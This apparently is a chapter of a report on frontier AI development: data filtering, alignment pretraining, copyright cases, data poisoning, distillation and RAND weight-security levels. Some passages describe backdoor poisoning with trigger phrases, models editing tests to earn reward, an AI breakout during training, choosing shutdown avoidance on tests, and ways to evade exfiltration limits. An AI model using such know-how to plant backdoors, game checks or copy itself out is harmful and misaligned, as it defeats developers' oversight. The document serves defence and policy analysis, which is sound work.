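The detailed experiments used models with at most about 7 billion weights. By the formula in the previous section, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2 × 10²² operations. The hypothetical frontier run described there would take about 2,600 times as many. Their models also had no instruction training and none of the long reinforcement learning that frontier models go through.

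Within this range, filtering affected larger models more, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in the protein models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, and because it is harder to find a labelling model much more capable than the one in training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one study that found a version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

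Frontier developers filter their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of those who mentioned doing so had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Thinking Machines Lab had just released two open-weight models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper describes the removal of dangerous abilities through data curation as an open research question, which seems fair.

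### Getting round the filter

Tse and colleagues' claim about capabilities that a model never learned is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't establish whether the model could learn them later or work them out.

The easiest way around filtering is to supply the missing material in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract beat every combination of defences. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. This is partly convincing, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert holding the abstract. A real weapons project would involve combining many papers and noticing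 which are wrong, and the experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could help with that.

This weakness is useful for hosted models, because the company can connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for customers it trusts and give everyone else only the filtered version. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject before answering, which gives a monitor more chances to catch misuse. Developers lose both advantages once people can download the weights.

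A strong model might also infer dangerous knowledge from ordinary science. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. The protein experiments offer some direct evidence. Between Maiwald and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the version trained without viral proteins improved at predicting viral mutations by about 36% as much as the unfiltered version did (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%). This improvement can only have come from proteins that the filter had left in. So "filtering works better at scale" means that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows. The filtered model's ability can grow too, and if it becomes good enough to help build a weapon, it is dangerous no matter how much better the unfiltered model would have been.

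Dangerous capabilities are hardest to filter out of training data when they involve cyberattacks. Filtering suits biology because the precise facts that matter probably come from a small share of documents. Hacking requires much the same understanding of software as programming does, so removing everything useful to an attacker would leave a model that programs poorly. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that removing all such dual-use material would severely damage a model's legitimate uses, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating offensive from defensive skill as an unsolved problem.

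Some researchers therefore keep the dual-use data but try to control where in the model the knowledge ends up. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al., 2026) trains a model with separate modules for dual-use subjects. A company could delete a module from the public version and keep it for vetted customers, without training two models. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed abilities as well as filtering the data did, and far better when only part of the data had labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a related technique to confine biology to a removable part of a model trained on Wikipedia. For hacking, somebody still has to decide which data belong in the module, which is difficult because a lesson on memory errors belongs both there and in the main model.

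### Text about AI

A developer can also use the training data to influence how a model behaves. If most of the training data about AI describes deception and revolt, a base model given a text that introduces an AI assistant may continue it with an assistant that deceives or rebels.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model. They generated millions of documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly, and added one kind or the other to the training data at about 1% of the total. They then asked the models questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would serve many harmful aims. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

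| Training data | Questions with matching added documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because the model could not just repeat what the added documents had said about the same situation. Good examples still improved its behavior there, and bad ones did no harm. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it's easier, since the company doesn't have to find and delete everything written on the subject. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of training still gave most of the benefit. Scores on a set of ordinary ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

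The difference shrank after post-training but didn't disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. Oddly, the model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which makes it hard to draw a simple rule about frightening stories. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later.

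Choosing the right option on a two-option test is also weak evidence that a model will behave well as an agent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that add such documents between pretraining and post-training, and finds mixed results. In one study, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, it tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason step by step, and the documents brought no clear gain in realistic chat and agent tests. The second result is more worrying for frontier developers because their models get a lot of reasoning training.

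Filtering training data is less reliable for preventing bad behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from particular documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. There are exceptions, since Tice and colleagues' filtered model improved. Developers can also keep unpleasant material but present it differently. *Safety Pretraining* proposes rewriting unsafe web pages as safer accounts and including examples of refusals from the start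 of training.

### Training tasks as data

In reinforcement learning, the company chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the environment, which for an agent might be a simulated computer with files and tools. These are choices about data as much as selecting web pages is, because they determine what the model becomes more likely to do. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't change them. If a company deleted every hacking guide from its web text but then trained the model on thousands of exercises in breaking into servers, the model would still learn to hack.

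Environments can also teach behavior that nobody intended. If the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, the model can earn it by fixing the program or by editing the tests. If editing the tests works, the algorithm reinforces it. The developer therefore has to check its environments for loopholes as well as dangerous subjects. Unlike a model learning from web text, an agent can also do damage while it is still learning. The breakout that led to OpenAI's halt in September 2026 happened during training.

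Leaving out a risky task is easy before training. Afterwards, deleting the task doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat all the training done since. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) explores a way to avoid this. The method freezes the original model, adds small sets of new weights, directs the learning from suspicious behaviour into one of those sets, and then deletes that set. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights and monitors with deliberate blind spots, which any real monitor would have.

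Some risky training tasks, such as exercises in finding software flaws, are worth keeping because they make a model more useful to defenders. A company can train two versions of the same base model, one with these exercises and one without, and give the first only to customers it has vetted. This costs much less than pretraining two models, but it protects the public only to the extent that the base model hasn't already learned to hack from ordinary code.

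## Choosing where the training data come from

The provenance of training data is the record of where each item came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. A model learns the same from a novel bought in a bookshop as from an identical copy taken from a pirate site, but the developer's legal position is very different. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) includes, among its safety measures, records of how a company collects, labels and maintains its data, partly so that people know a dataset's limits before they use it.

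The table compares the main sources. Most developers mix several.

| Source | Legal risk | Security risk | Quality risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Copyright and privacy claims, especially if the crawler ignored an opt-out or a paywall | Anyone can put up a page for the crawler to collect | Spam, duplicates, errors and a lot of machine-written text |
| Bought or licensed works | Low, if the seller owns the rights and the terms allow training | Low, though a supplier can be careless or hacked | Good but narrow, and expensive in bulk |
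| Users' conversations | Privacy law, and the company's promises to its customers | The model may repeat one person's secrets to another, and users can plant bad examples | Close to real use, but full of mistakes |
| Synthetic text (text that a model wrote for training) | Depends on what the generating model learned from | Hidden faults in that model can carry over | Repeats its errors and loses rare material |
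| Answers from rival models | Breach of the rival's terms of use | The rival can cut off access or alter its answers | May copy the style better than the skill |

### Users' conversations

Developers can learn from users' chats what people want from a model and where it fails them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Business customers' data usually gets stronger protection. Anthropic had not trained on consumers' chats by default, but in August 2025 it began asking consumers to allow it, with the switch already set to "on". It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days.

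Users who never open the settings page have consented only weakly to having their conversations used for training, and a friend whose illness they describe hasn't consented at all.

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for about $200, mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). Those passages came from the web, but a model trained on private chats could memorise them in the same way. The company could then delete the chats from its servers but would have no reliable way to remove them from the model's weights.

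### Copying a book and training on it

A developer may copy the same book several times. It downloads the book, stores it, copies it again during training, and may then run a model that reproduces passages for users. In the United States, the company can argue that any of these acts is fair use, an exception to copyright. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (above all whether it is "transformative", or serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A company can have a good defence for one copy and none for another, so even if training on a book is fair use, downloading a pirated copy of it may not be.

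In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that the company had bought, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent general library was not. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) quotes his finding that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another, knowing that they were pirated. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Alsup did not decide whether pirating a book only to train on it could be fair use, because Anthropic had kept the copies even after deciding not to train on them.

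Anthropic settled, and the court approved the terms in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before fees, which is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, the total would have been about $72 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled even though it had won on the larger legal question.

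The list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because it includes only books with a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration, and because many downloads were probably duplicates. Owners of other books received nothing but can still sue. The settlement also does not bar claims about what Claude writes or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed against the settlement.

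In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, but much more grudgingly. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, but also that the thirteen authors suing Meta had not produced evidence of this harm. He also disagreed with Alsup about piracy, judging Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. The authors are still suing over uploads, because Meta used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file normally send pieces of it to others at the same time. Meta replies that uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*.

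Claims about how a developer acquired its data can be easier to bring than claims about training. In June 2026 another judge let a film producer's $359 million suit against Meta go ahead, although the producer had not identified which models Meta trained on its films. Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk* explains that the producer was suing over the downloading and sharing of the films rather than training. Meta suggests that people on its network may have downloaded them for private use.

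### The main decisions of 2026

On 29 September the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine for court judgments to compete with Westlaw, a legal database. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 training memoranda, which paired questions based on Westlaw's headnotes (editors' summaries of points of law) with passages from judgments. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to improve a legal research service. ROSS could have worked from the judgments, which are free. The headnotes were easier, but the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's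 *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

The court also counted harm to a developing market in licences for training data, which the two California judges had refused to do. According to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Chhabria considered the argument circular because anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission, so counting the missing fee as harm would make every unlicensed use harmful by definition. The Third Circuit did not answer this objection. Baker Botts suggests that the rulings may be consistent if lost fees matter only when the use isn't transformative.

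The court expressly distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only return existing passages, from models that write new text, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company may train a chatbot on novels. The ruling seems most dangerous for developers of specialised products. A company that trained a medical assistant on a publisher's reference works and sold it to the publisher's hospital customers would be in a position much like ROSS's.

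Two pending cases could matter more for general models. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over lyrics, and in October Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on fair use without ruling. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*, the publishers cited nearly 120,000 requests to Claude for new lyrics in six months as a sign of competition, but Lee questioned whether this threatened the market for the publishers' lyrics. In September, OpenAI asked a New York court to find that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary by the newspaper's automated system, found no ruling by 5 November.

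European law instead has an exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. In November Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach that court. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar thought the exception generally covers training. But he advised the court not to decide this, because nobody had shown that Google trained on articles from Like Company, the Hungarian publisher.

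Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch an article to answer a question. *Setback for Google* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports his view that these may infringe publishers' rights if they bypass a paywall or recognisably reuse an article's wording. The court usually follows its advisers but has yet to rule. A Munich court took a harder line on training in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of German song lyrics, which the exception did not cover. A developer that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs to record whether each site had opted out on the day it was crawled, and to test whether its models memorise training data.

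### Poisoned documents

An attacker who poisons training data often plants documents that teach the model a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack was unreliable with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model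 size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

One person could write 250 web pages in an afternoon. Getting them into the training data is harder, but Carlini and colleagues showed one way in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some public datasets are lists of links, and the linked domains can expire. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

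The 2025 experiment doesn't show that a frontier model would be equally easy to poison, since the largest model tested was much smaller. Producing gibberish is also easy for a model to learn and does limited damage. The experiment did not establish whether a similar number of documents in pretraining could teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safety training, or whether such a backdoor would survive the long post-training that commercial models go through. A developer's ordinary quality filter might well remove pages of random tokens. A more dangerous attack would use documents that look normal, which a filter for biological weapons is not designed to catch. Good provenance records at least let the developer find everything that came from a suspect site and remove it before the next training run.

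### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers generate text when they can't find enough of the kind they want, such as worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model in a series mostly on the previous one's output, and rare material gradually disappeared. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that the decline largely stopped when synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Most developers add synthetic text in this way, so collapse is probably manageable.

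Text written by a model can pass on that model's traits even when it seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, chose the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different base models. A company that trains on its own models' text therefore has more reason to worry about this than one that trains on text from a rival's models.

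Distillation is routine inside a company, which may use its largest model to teach a cheaper one. Disputes arise when a rival sends a company's hosted model many thousands of prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model on the pairs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic identified the companies, and the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the rival models improved.

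Training on the answers of another company's model is mostly a matter of contract law. Developers' terms typically forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. Copyright gives developers little help, because the US Copyright Office refuses to register machine-written text without enough human authorship. Critics also say it is hypocritical for companies that trained on other people's writing without asking to object when others train on their models' answers. The companies can answer that customers accept their terms when opening an account, but many websites also have terms against scraping, so the two cases differ less than this answer suggests.

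The origins of a distilled model's training data are also hard to trace. The company that made it doesn't know what the rival's model was trained on, and can't rule out that that model's answers contain copyrighted song lyrics.

### How much to publish

Publishers can't sue or ask for payment if they don't know that a company used their work. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) makes this complaint about the Google case. Disclosure can be incomplete even under court supervision. In a California case, Meta disclosed training on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

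Safety is another reason to publish information about training data. Belfield points out that a description of the data would help governments judge whether a model might have dangerous biological abilities, for instance because it trained on biological sequences, and whether the company had guarded against data poisoning. Outsiders can also find problems the developer missed. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse through the links in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. It could do so only because the list of links was public.

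Companies object to disclosing their training data on the grounds that their choice of data is a trade secret, and Belfield notes the allegation that they also fear giving evidence to people who might sue them. Avoiding liability is a poor reason for secrecy from the public's point of view, but a strong incentive, since the company that discloses most is the easiest to sue. A rule that binds every company weakens this incentive. Security is a better reason for withholding some sources than others. A full list would show an attacker trying to poison the data which obscure sites to buy or edit, but hiding the use of Wikipedia has no security benefit.

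The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The summary covers every stage of training. The company has to:

- give the approximate amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in broad ranges;
- name the large public datasets it used, and say whether it licensed works from rights holders;
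- describe its web crawling and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken (smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
- say whether it used customers' data or synthetic text, and which models wrote the synthetic text;
- explain how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The company doesn't have to list individual works, so a novelist can't look up her book. A small news site may also fall outside the top 10%. An attacker learns mainly about large sites that were easy to guess. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, also requires only a high-level summary.

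Belfield proposes giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. This seems right for a complete list of sources, which an auditor could check against a publisher's complaint or a known poisoning attempt without publishing it. Otherwise, such details tend to come out in court. Music Business Worldwide reports in *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* that the publishers' latest complaint relies heavily on the company's internal records, but they filed it in July 2026, nearly three years after they first sued.

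## Choosing how well to secure the model during development

Once training is under way, the developer has something worth stealing. Every checkpoint is a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, whatever the developer has decided about releasing it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and can fine-tune away its refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The same is true of the safeguards on stolen models. In some ways theft is worse than deliberate publication, because defenders get no warning and outside researchers get no chance to study the model. But it can also do less damage if the thief doesn't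 share the copy. A spy agency would probably keep it private, while a criminal might sell it or post it online.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. They contain the results of everything the company spent on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture (how the model's layers fit together), but may be able to work it out from the weights.

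Weights are also easier to protect than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data is public. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read the whole file. Even so, RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

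### RAND's five security levels

For the RAND study, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of getting closer to a company's weights, from out-of-date software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. With the experts, they estimated how likely each was to work for each of five classes of attacker against an ordinary technology company. For example, according to RAND's summary for the press (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in the company's machine learning software, and the best-resourced state more than 80%.

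These estimates are for a single operation. If each attempt had a hypothetical 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker and listed the minimum measures a company would need to meet it. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
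|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Storage of weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defence |
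| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even while the model runs, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no connection to the outside world, hardware and software from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

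RAND defines each level by which attackers it stops, and the list of measures is only an estimate of what that takes. A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its model to a criminal gang because someone left an old copy on a badly protected machine. Better encryption elsewhere wouldn't prevent that theft. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

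RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". At that level, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network, with rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. But a company that sells access also needs copies that customers can reach over the internet. For these copies, RAND proposes new hardware modelled on the devices that banks and others use to hold secret keys. Those devices can use a key without revealing it, and the new hardware could similarly answer requests without revealing the weights. Companies would probably also need help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years.

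The experts disagreed most about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known thefts is not very reassuring.

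### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave a similar personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

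Anthropic's own account is consistent with these claims, though none of them comes from a published audit. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. The company did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

SL3 should be achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the level down into 262 specific controls, which RAND estimates a company could put in place within six to twelve months. In May 2024, RAND had already listed the measures to take first, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, and judged all of them feasible within a year. If two of the best-funded developers are still short of SL3, the main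 reason is probably not that they don't know what to do.

The models have become more attractive to spies. Gupta cites US officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A state that stole the models behind this work might gain the same ability.

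### Limiting outgoing data

Because the weights are so large, a company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte (the figures in this example are invented). The whole file is

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte.

At 10 megabytes a second, a speed many home internet connections can reach, copying a one-terabyte model takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A thief could finish over a weekend, while the staff were away. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days.

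A service that sends out only text can work under such a limit if it isn't too popular. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 billion tokens of answers. A company that needed more could divide the service among ten groups of machines with a separate limit for each, but a thief who got into all ten could copy a tenth of the file from each and finish in ten days. The thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Rounding each weight to half a byte, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly, would cut the 100 days to 50.

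SL4 requires limits in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set in software. The company also has to monitor for unusual transfers. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a delay of 100 days would not stop such an intruder by itself. With monitoring, the thief has to stay hidden while sending data every day for months.

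RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both sides could be right about different systems. A research model with a few hundred users inside the company can run under a tight limit, but a public service that generates video probably can't. Limits on network traffic also don't prevent someone from copying the model to a disk and carrying it out of the building.

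### How company frameworks set the level

Company safety frameworks generally require that more dangerous models be protected against more capable attackers. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only Naver's has no clause on securing the weights. Cohere and NVIDIA promise security but set no capability threshold at which they would increase it. OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" while developing any model that reaches its High level, but that phrase doesn't specify which attackers the controls must stop.

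A threshold for security should measure what the model could do for someone who stole it. xAI requires its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This may be a sensible test for a product, but a model could pass it by refusing to answer, and a thief can train the refusals away.

Anthropic's policy is more explicit about attackers. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026), which words the thresholds somewhat differently. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale.

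| What the model can do | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026: Anthropic's plan | Version 3.0: advice to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3: protection against theft by non-state attackers | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams to make new and far worse weapons | ASL-4 expected, with details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
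| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4: protection against theft by states | "Moonshot" research on security, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic's ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but ASL-3 left "sophisticated insiders" out of the threats it covered. These are people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. On a broad reading, that definition could include hundreds of people, some of them outside Anthropic.

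In 2025 Anthropic required itself to achieve security against states before going ahead with the most capable models. In version 3.0 of its policy, this became a recommendation to the industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The promise Anthropic withdrew was about future models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, correctly stresses that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic has started the moonshot projects, as it announced in April 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has separate recommendations for the industry.

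Version 3.0 also changes which attackers developers should defend against. The recommended security must withstand the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies and states that belong to such a regime need not treat each other as threats, though no such regime exists yet. However, the recommendations for models that dramatically speed up research cover insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive.

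Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. This is partly convincing for security, because one company's excellent defences do little good if a state can steal a comparable model from another. But the argument for staying at the frontier assumes that careful companies will then control the best models, and a company that can't stop a state from stealing its models can't ensure this.

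### The cost in research speed

Rosen says stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow research. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Good software eases this tradeoff by letting researchers run experiments through a program that returns results without giving them the weights. At SL5, disruption is harder to avoid. For instance, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a broken product.

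A company might accept these costs out of self-interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is six months ahead of its rivals. Strict security would slow its work and reduce the lead to 4.8 months, but would also cut the chance of a theft that wipes out the lead from 40% to 10%. The expected lead is then

- without strict security: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months;
- with strict security: 0.9 × 4.8 ≈ 4.3 months.

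The company can expect a longer lead with strict security, even though it slows development. But if the chance of theft without strict security were only 20%, the expected lead without it would be 4.8 months, and the company would do better to take the risk. The two choices give the same expected lead when the chance of theft is 28%.

This calculation leaves out the harm the thief does with the model. Other people bear most of that harm, so a company that considers only its own position will tend to spend too little on security. That is a good reason to agree with Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who told the *Financial Times* that the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

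Companies also have to start early. Some of the higher-level security measures take years to build, while a model can cross a capability threshold in the middle of a training run. A developer that waits until tests show a model is dangerous will have that model before it can secure it properly. RAND recommends getting the lower levels right first, but says that a company in a hurry should start on the slowest parts of the higher levels at the same time.

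### When the company plans to publish the weights

RAND points out that guarding individual copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. Before publication, security still lets the developer decide whether and when to publish. Tests may show that the model is too dangerous to publish, or that software makers need a few weeks' warning to repair flaws it can find. If someone has already stolen a checkpoint, the developer has lost that choice. A company that publishes a model trained on filtered data but keeps an unfiltered version for vetted customers has to protect the unfiltered version for as long as it remains dangerous.

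Tampering is a separate risk from theft. An attacker who can change the weights or the training data might plant a backdoor, which the developer would then distribute to everyone who downloads the model and couldn't recall. RAND's levels deal with theft and copying, so a high level doesn't guarantee protection against tampering. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, and users can check their download against it. But if the attacker changed the weights before the developer computed the fingerprint, the altered model will pass the check. Open-weight developers therefore have reason to control who can modify a model from the start of training, even if they don't mind people copying it later.

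### Keeping a model under test contained

Besides preventing theft, developers have to stop a model under test from acting on the outside world. This is a different problem because the model is already inside the company's systems, often with permission to run code, and can do damage while sending out very little data. The limit of 10 gigabytes a day that delayed the thief for 100 days would let through millions of short commands to other people's computers. Containment depends on blocking connections altogether, and on someone being able to see what the model is doing and stop it. The two problems overlap if a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine.

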